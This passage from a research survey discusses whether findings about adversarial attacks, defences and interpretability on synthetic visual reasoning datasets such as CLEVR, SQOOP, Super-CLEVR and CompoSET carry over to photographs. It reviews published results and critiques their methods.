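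In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when its visual input gets worse. They trained small transformers of the same design on GQA, giving one the objects that people had recorded for each photograph and the other features from a detector. The first answered 91.5% of the validation questions correctly, and the second 61.7%.

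Transformers compute attention several times in parallel, and each of these calculations is called a head. In the model with perfect sight, how sharply a head focused depended clearly on the operation the question required, such as choosing a colour. This relation was much weaker in the ordinary model. As more heads were switched off at random, the model with perfect sight lost accuracy early for some operations and late for others, while in the ordinary model the type of operation seemed to make no difference.

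A model trained on CLEVR is probably more like the model with perfect sight, because cubes and spheres are easy to recognise. If an attack on CLEVR works by disrupting one distinct step, such as finding the sphere, a model for photographs may have no equally distinct step to disrupt. This supports caution about explanations but isn't proof, because the measure records only how concentrated the attention is, not where it falls, as Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge.

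They also found that some of these patterns can persist after the change. When they continued training the model with perfect sight on the detector's features, the heads still depended on the type of question, although less than before, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.3%.

Attention maps may also be harder to read on photographs because much of the attention falls outside the relevant regions when a model receives a grid of features, as MAC does on CLEVR. *GQA* reports that only 43% of the attention fell on the relevant regions with grid features, compared with about 80% when models received features of detected objects. An experimenter who wants readable maps on photographs therefore has to add an object detector, which an attack could also fool.

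### Defences that worked on handwritten digits

Researchers have been moving from simple pictures to photographs for longer in image classification than in visual reasoning. MNIST contains small grey pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Like CLEVR, MNIST has simple objects on a plain background, and ordinary models make very few errors on it. MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels and CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32, so image size explains little of the difference in results between them.

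*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and found ways to evade all of them. Some had seemed to work on MNIST's handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR's photographs. One method used principal components, the directions in which a dataset's images vary, ordered from most variation to least. Adversarial digits had unusually large values on the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the margins of MNIST images, which are nearly always black, so any noise there stands out. The difference disappeared on photographs, which have no blank margin.

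A program that looks for unexpected texture on CLEVR's grey floor might detect every case of background noise. It would be useless on a photograph of a lawn, because grass has texture even when no noise has been added.

Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that are continually altered to fool it. On MNIST, the resulting networks withstood attacks on new digits almost as well as on the training digits. On CIFAR-10, they withstood attacks on the training photographs but often not on new ones.

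Schmidt and colleagues also proved that robustness can require more data than accuracy. In one idealised case, two classes of points scatter around opposite centres in d dimensions. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with √d. In another case, every coordinate takes one of two values, so a simple threshold removes the adversarial noise and no extra data is needed. They think this partly explains why MNIST is easy to defend, since its pixels are nearly all black or white.

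SHAPES, with its flat colours, probably resembles MNIST in this respect, whereas CLEVR's shading and reflections make its pixels more like those of a photograph. But CLEVR has only 96 kinds of object, and if all scene sizes are about equally common, its 70,000 training images contain about 4,700 examples of each. Adversarial training might therefore succeed on CLEVR and fail on photographs, where many kinds of object are rare.

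Ding and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel statistics of MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs but kept the content recognisable. They smoothed the digits, which produces more grey, and pushed the colours of the photographs towards their extremes. Ordinary training gave similar clean accuracy on the altered versions, but adversarially trained models became less robust on the smoothed digits and more robust on the saturated photographs. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how robust a model can become on a dataset, and a change as simple as softer lighting in CLEVR could alter the result of a defence experiment.

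A defence may not even carry over from some photographs to others, as Jia and colleagues found with CLIP.

### How much a failure on an easy scene counts

Johnson and colleagues warned from the start that accuracy on CLEVR is "not an end goal in itself". They pointed out that a system built by hand with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might work well there without generalising to real scenes. Some later models partly fit that description. Shrestha and colleagues note that the *Transparency by Design* model learns from functional programs, which natural datasets don't have, and that NS-VQA uses highly specialised image features.

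The warning applies to robustness too. A system that turns every picture into a list of at most ten objects, each of one of 96 kinds, discards nearly everything else, so it might well ignore faint noise on the floor. But this would work only because the 96 kinds cover every object that can appear, and nobody has a complete list of kinds for photographs.

Defenders of simple scenes can argue that failures on them still count, because Andreas and colleagues meant SHAPES as a necessary test, a view that Shrestha and colleagues quote with approval. If faint noise makes a model miss a green cube on an empty floor, there is little reason to trust the same model with a photograph of a crowded street.

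A scene that is easy for people isn't always easy for a model. The detector trained on Visual Genome did badly on CLEVR because the objects were unfamiliar, not because they were hard to see. QCG answers fewer than half of CLEVR's questions correctly, yet it does better than MAC on VQA v2.0 in the same comparison. These results are one more reason to check a model's clean accuracy before attacking it.

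What a failure on CLEVR shows also depends on which model fails. Nobody uses a copy of MAC trained on CLEVR to answer questions about photographs, so its failures are evidence against its design and training method, and perhaps against its encoder. When a general vision-language model fails on a CLEVR scene, it is using the same weights that people use on their own pictures.

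## Similar synthetic testbeds in vision-language research

Researchers have built many other synthetic testbeds, usually to isolate a single weakness of vision-language models. CLEVR-XAI tests heatmaps, CLEVR-CoGenT tests how models handle new combinations of attributes, and CLOSURE tests how they handle new combinations of phrases. Few of these testbeds involve an attacker, but they can reveal weaknesses that a model had before any attack.

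### Language understanding

*ShapeWorld* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) is a program that generates datasets, rather than one fixed dataset. A model receives a 64 by 64 picture of coloured shapes with a caption such as "A white circle is above a pentagon", and classifies the caption as true or false of the picture. The program writes captions with a formal grammar of English that links each sentence to a logical statement, so it can check every caption against the scene. Experimenters can set different rules for training and test scenes. In one dataset, training scenes contain one, two, three or five shapes, test scenes contain six, and yellow rectangles appear only in the test scenes.

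Kuhnle and Copestake argue for artificial data in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* (2017). Photographs show what people like to photograph, so the animals in the VQA dataset are mostly cats and dogs. People also rarely ask about objects that aren't there, so "yes" is usually the right answer to "Do you see a...?". A single accuracy figure on such data doesn't show which abilities a model has. They therefore recommend testing abilities separately, on clean data, with test scenes that differ from the training scenes. Like Andreas and colleagues with SHAPES, they consider success on artificial data necessary but not sufficient, and accept that it may not translate directly into better results on photographs.

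The results on spatial captions show what separate tests can reveal. The best model judged 64% of the test captions correctly. Another model, which multiplies image features by caption features, judged 54% correctly, but its accuracy varied widely with the kind of caption. It rejected 98% of the incorrect captions that had the direction reversed but accepted only 4% of the correct captions worded in general terms, so it had mostly learned to reject captions. An image network trained only to name shapes and colours was right about 98% of the time, so poor visual recognition wasn't the reason.

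An experimenter who attacked this model only on captions with reversed directions would start from near-perfect clean accuracy, even though the model can barely distinguish spatial relations. Clean accuracy on yes/no questions therefore needs to be high both when the correct answer is yes and when it is no.

Kuhnle and Copestake didn't test the models on photographs, but they note that one kind of model that ignores word order failed on ShapeWorld after doing well on real-world data in earlier work. They also expect models that build up meaning from parts to be less vulnerable to adversarial examples. The background attack gives this expectation little support, since its same-category version fooled N2NMN, a module network, on every CLEVR pair.

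Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested a narrower ability with a dataset called SQOOP. Each 64 by 64 pixel picture contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one of them is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 possible objects, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. The experimenter trains the model on questions that pair each object with only k others. At k = 1, training covers 144 questions, and the other 4,896 form the test. If the letter A appears in training questions only with B, the model can treat "A" and "B" as a single cue and never learn what each word means by itself.

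The pictures are also designed to prevent guessing. When the question is whether A is left of B, the picture always contains both letters, another object that A is left of, and another that is left of B. A model therefore has to find both A and B and compare their positions.

MAC and FiLM both made errors on fewer than 1% of new pictures in a control version where training covered all the questions. At k = 1, the average error rate was 13.7% for MAC and 34.7% for FiLM, where chance is 50%. MAC's results varied a lot between runs. Three of the 15 runs had error rates of about 0.5%, and in those MAC had learned to focus one step on each of the two objects named in the question.

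A module network solved every version when Bahdanau and colleagues gave it a suitable layout, in which two modules each find one object and a third compares them. It often failed at k = 1 when it had to learn the layout or which words each module should use. N2NMN learns both, so its module for finding A may also depend on the word "B", much as its module for finding a red object also used the word "right".

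Training pictures in the original SQOOP can still show the letter A next to a letter that it never appears with in training questions. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) describes a harder version in which each picture contains only the two objects in the question, so the training pictures don't show the new pairs together either.

SQOOP is still in use. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) used it to test a network whose modules exchange information more strongly when their internal rhythms match. At the hardest setting, the network beat the other models by 5.1 percentage points, but a variant without the rhythms did equally well. They chose SQOOP because no standard dataset gives an experimenter the same control over the number of familiar pairs. They warn that a good score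 is evidence that a model can recombine what it knows, not that it can reason about complex questions in general.

None of these SQOOP experiments includes photographs. C-VQA tests new combinations on photographs, but it has no equivalent of k.

### Misleading cues, explanations and causes

CLEVR-Hans, which Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting introduced in 2021, is a dataset of CLEVR-style pictures sorted into classes, where an attribute can be correlated with the correct class in training but not in the test. For example, pictures in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test. In the version with three classes, an ordinary image classifier's accuracy fell from about 99% on pictures that kept the training correlations to about 70% on pictures that didn't. One of the three classes has no misleading cue,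 so accuracy on the other two probably fell further than these averages suggest.

An attacker could exploit the colour cue in CLEVR-Hans, like those in CLEVR-CoGenT, by making a blue cube look slightly grey. Researchers know which cues a model has learned from CLEVR-Hans because the cues were planted, whereas with photographs they can often only guess. The drop in accuracy, however, was measured on rendered scenes.

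CLEVR-X, by Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, adds explanations in words to CLEVR. A program used the scene graphs to write about 3.6 million explanations for some 850,000 questions. An explanation for a question about the colour of the cube to the right of the sphere would mention the green cube and its position. A program can check every statement against the scene, so an experimenter could find out whether an attacked model describes the scene wrongly or describes it correctly and still gives the wrong answer. Some photograph datasets also have explanations, but people wrote them, and two people may give different reasons for the same answer. An explanation in words, like an attention map, can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

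CLEVRER extends CLEVR to videos of colliding objects. Yi, Gan and colleagues generated 20,000 videos, with questions about what happens, why it happens, what will happen next, and what would have happened if one object had been missing. A version of MAC answered about 86% of the descriptive questions but only about 14% of those about a missing object. A physics simulator supplies the correct answers to the missing-object questions. For real video, such answers are very hard to establish with certainty because a camera records only what happened.

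### Changing one factor at a time

Super-CLEVR, by Li, Wang and colleagues in 2023, separates some of the differences between CLEVR and photographs. Its scenes show model vehicles, such as buses and motorbikes, and the generator can vary four factors independently:

- visual complexity, such as how much detail the objects have
- question redundancy, meaning how many unnecessary details a question contains ("the large red bus" when there is only one bus)
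- concept distribution, or whether all kinds of object are about equally common or some are rare
- concept composition, or how strongly attributes go together, for example if most buses are red

Li, Wang and colleagues trained models on one setting of a factor and tested them on its other settings. They also built a model that separates vision from reasoning and represents uncertainty about each object. It held up better than the other models under changes in three of the four factors.

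This design suits questions of transfer because researchers can use it to find out why a finding fails to carry over. Suppose an attack succeeds on 95% of questions about simple scenes and on 85% when only the visual complexity rises. The complexity must then account for the difference, apart from sampling error and variation between training runs. A comparison of CLEVR with VQA v2.0 can't support that conclusion, because the two datasets differ in more than visual complexity.

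Changing one factor at a time can still miss effects that appear only when factors change together. Take these made-up success rates:

| | Simple scenes | Complex scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All objects about equally common | 95% | 85% |
| Some objects rare | 90% | 50% |

Complexity alone lowers the rate by 10 points and rare objects alone lower it by 5, so adding the two effects would give 80% in the last cell. The actual rate is 50%, perhaps because the model makes different errors when an object is both rare and hard to see. Photographs usually combine all of these difficulties. With three settings for each factor, testing every combination takes 81 datasets, while changing one factor at a time from a common starting point takes nine. Even all 81 would leave out camera noise and anything else the generator doesn't model.

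### How information moves through current models

Researchers also use simple scenes to study the internal workings of general vision-language models. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) traced how information from an image reaches the answer. These models split the image and the question into tokens and compute a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at every layer. The answer comes from the last token. Information from the image can reach that token directly or through the question tokens.

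The pictures show coloured shapes in the cells of a 3 by 3 grid on a white background. They come in pairs that differ in one feature. For example, one picture has a red square to the left of a blue circle, and its partner has the square to the right. The question about where the square is stays the same. The intervention then goes like this:

1. Run the model on the first picture. It answers "left".
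2. Run it on the second picture, where it answers "right", and save the hidden states.
3. Run the first picture again, but replace the hidden states of the question tokens with those saved from the second run.

If the model now answers "right", it was relying on information the question tokens had picked up from the image. If it still answers "left", it was reading the image tokens directly. This test resembles the one with swapped attention maps, but it swaps hidden states instead.

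Salazar and colleagues also replaced the states at one layer at a time and measured how far the answer moved:

(P(new answer) after the swap − P(new answer) before) / (P(new answer) on the second picture − P(new answer) before).

If the probability of "right" is 0.02 on the first picture, 0.92 on the second and 0.74 after the swap, the score is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. So the replaced tokens at that layer carry enough information to produce most of the difference in probability between the two pictures.

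With the question tokens replaced at every layer, the answers of Qwen3-VL-4B followed those tokens this often:

| Task | Shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0.0% of 200 pairs | 3.3% of 61 |
| Saying where one object is relative to another | 98.0% of 200 | 91.4% of 959 |
| Saying where an object is in the picture | 0.0% of 200 | 89.9% of 1,770 |

The finding on shapes carried over to natural images for naming objects and relating them to each other, but not for saying where an object is. The model located shapes by reading the image directly, but it used the question tokens to locate objects in natural images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs often contain distracting objects, so the model may first have to work out which object the question means.

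Anyone who studied location questions only on shapes, and then defended the direct route against an attack, would be protecting the wrong route for photographs. The same weights process both kinds of image, so this mismatch shows much more directly than a difference in accuracy that an explanation based on shapes can fail to carry over to photographs.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though. The paired shape pictures differed in which of four positions an object occupied, whereas the paired natural images were left-right mirror images. Of the 1,846 natural-image questions about relations before pairing, 408 used CLEVR-style scenes, although the same pattern held in each of the five collections. InternVL3.5-4B behaved much like the Qwen model, but LLaVA-1.5-7B used the question tokens for location even on shapes. The route also depends on the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible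 answers, Qwen began to use the question tokens for naming shapes as well.

Blocking a route can give a misleading picture of what a model normally does. When Salazar and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to the image, Qwen still named shapes with 100% accuracy by using the other route, even though the swaps had shown that it normally reads them directly. An experimenter who blocked a route in an attacked model and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the attack hadn't used it.

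### Strengthening and weakening features

Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, looked for individual features inside Qwen3-VL-8B that contribute to visual reasoning. The test pictures show objects on a 4 by 4 grid, each with one of 15 shapes, 12 colours and two sizes. Seven kinds of question test abilities such as counting, comparing and completing a pattern. A separate program recomputed the answers to all 9,000 questions and found no mistakes.

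Zhou trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In this case, it uses at most 32 of 32,768 features at a time. Each active feature has a strength z and a direction f, and the intervention changes the hidden state h of an image token to

h′ = h + Σ (λ − 1) · z · f,

with the sum running over the chosen features. Setting λ to 2 doubles their contribution, 0.5 halves it and 0 removes it.

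One set contained features that respond more strongly to a particular kind of task. Zhou doubled these, then combined them with features that distinguish reasoning from plain captioning and halved the combined set. The accuracy changes below are in percentage points, on 1,500 examples for each dataset:

| Dataset | Images | Accuracy before | Task features doubled | Combined set halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
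| Zhou's own | grid of shapes | 70.6% | +0.22 | −2.33 |
| CLEVR | rendered scenes | 53.2% | +1.53 | −2.68 |
| NLVR2 | photographs | 89.5% | +2.54 | −6.29 |
| VSR | photographs | 82.8% | +1.37 | −4.53 |
| SNLI-VE | photographs | 40.7% | −0.33 | −3.18 |

Zhou concludes that useful features interfere with each other when combined. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it strengthened one set of features and weakened the other. If the features help the model, doubling them should raise accuracy and halving them should lower it, even without interference. Zhou chose the two values of λ so that the overall changes to the hidden states would be equally large, but the changes still point in different directions. A fairer test would double both sets, or halve both, and match the size of the changes in some other way.

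The controls also weaken the claim. When Zhou shuffled which features belonged to the combined set and halved the resulting set, 14.7% of the answers changed on the grid pictures, as many as with the real set in a comparable test. Accuracy fell by 0.67 points with the shuffled features and by 1.67 with the real ones, so the choice of features explains at most one point of the drop. The gain of 0.22 points on Zhou's own pictures is only about three answers out of 1,500, which could easily be chance.

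Halving the combined set lowered accuracy on all five datasets, so the drop carried over from the grid to photographs, but it was almost three times as large on NLVR2 as on the grid. The SNLI-VE result is hard to interpret because Zhou converted the dataset to a two-option task, and the model scored 40.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Single edits to complex pictures

A small edit in *CompoSET* changes the correct answer, unlike one in an adversarial attack, so the model's answer should change too. A model whose answer never changed after a small edit would look perfectly robust in an attack study but fail this test.

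*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) starts with 80 generated scenes that look like photographs. An image generator made an average of about 22 edited versions of each, for example by turning a red tin blue. The dataset contains 1,776 pairs and 16 types of edit, including changes of colour, number, position and pose. An edit changes about 8% of the pixels on average, compared with about 97% between paired images in several earlier benchmarks. One of the researchers inspected every candidate and discarded 22.4% of them. In a later check of 300 pairs, two still had unintended changes.

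The main tests involve dual encoders, models such as CLIP that turn an image and a caption into separate lists of numbers and score how well the two match. Each pair of pictures comes with two captions, which gives four scores. The model passes only if both correct matches score higher than both incorrect ones. If the four scores were in random order, the model would pass in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 16.7% of the time.

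All 22 dual encoders scored below this level. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, passed on 13.9% of the pairs, although it scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier benchmark with less closely matched images. The encoders did particularly badly when two objects swapped colours. They passed on 17.2% to 52.4% of pairs in which one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 passed on at most 5.8% of the colour swaps. Encoders can apparently often detect that a picture contains something red without identifying which object is red.

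Scoring below chance sounds worse than it is. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Picture with red tin | Picture with blue tin |
|---|---|---|
| "a red metal tin" | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "a blue metal tin" | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Each caption scores higher with the correct picture, so the model has detected the edit. It still fails because the second caption scores slightly higher than the first for both pictures. This outcome is likely when the pictures are nearly identical. A model that couldn't detect the edit and always favoured the same caption would score 0%, not 16.7%. Delisle and Perona interpret the low scores on colour swaps as a systematic preference for the wrong assignment, but a preference for one caption or one picture could also produce them.

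They conclude that much of the apparent progress on earlier benchmarks came from images that differed in too many ways. Not all of their results fit this conclusion, because every encoder also scored at or below chance on Winoground, which uses real photographs that are not closely matched.

General vision-language models need a different test, in which they choose between two captions or two pictures. On a subset of 200 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. Sonnet 4.6 had also written the dataset's scene descriptions and captions, which may have helped it.

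In the dataset's documentation, Delisle and Perona warn against using CompoSET to make claims about open-ended visual reasoning beyond its 16 types of edit. They also list what it leaves out, including changes in lighting or weather and several edits at once. All the pictures come from one image generator, and the paper compares results with benchmarks that use real photographs without making the same edits to those photographs.
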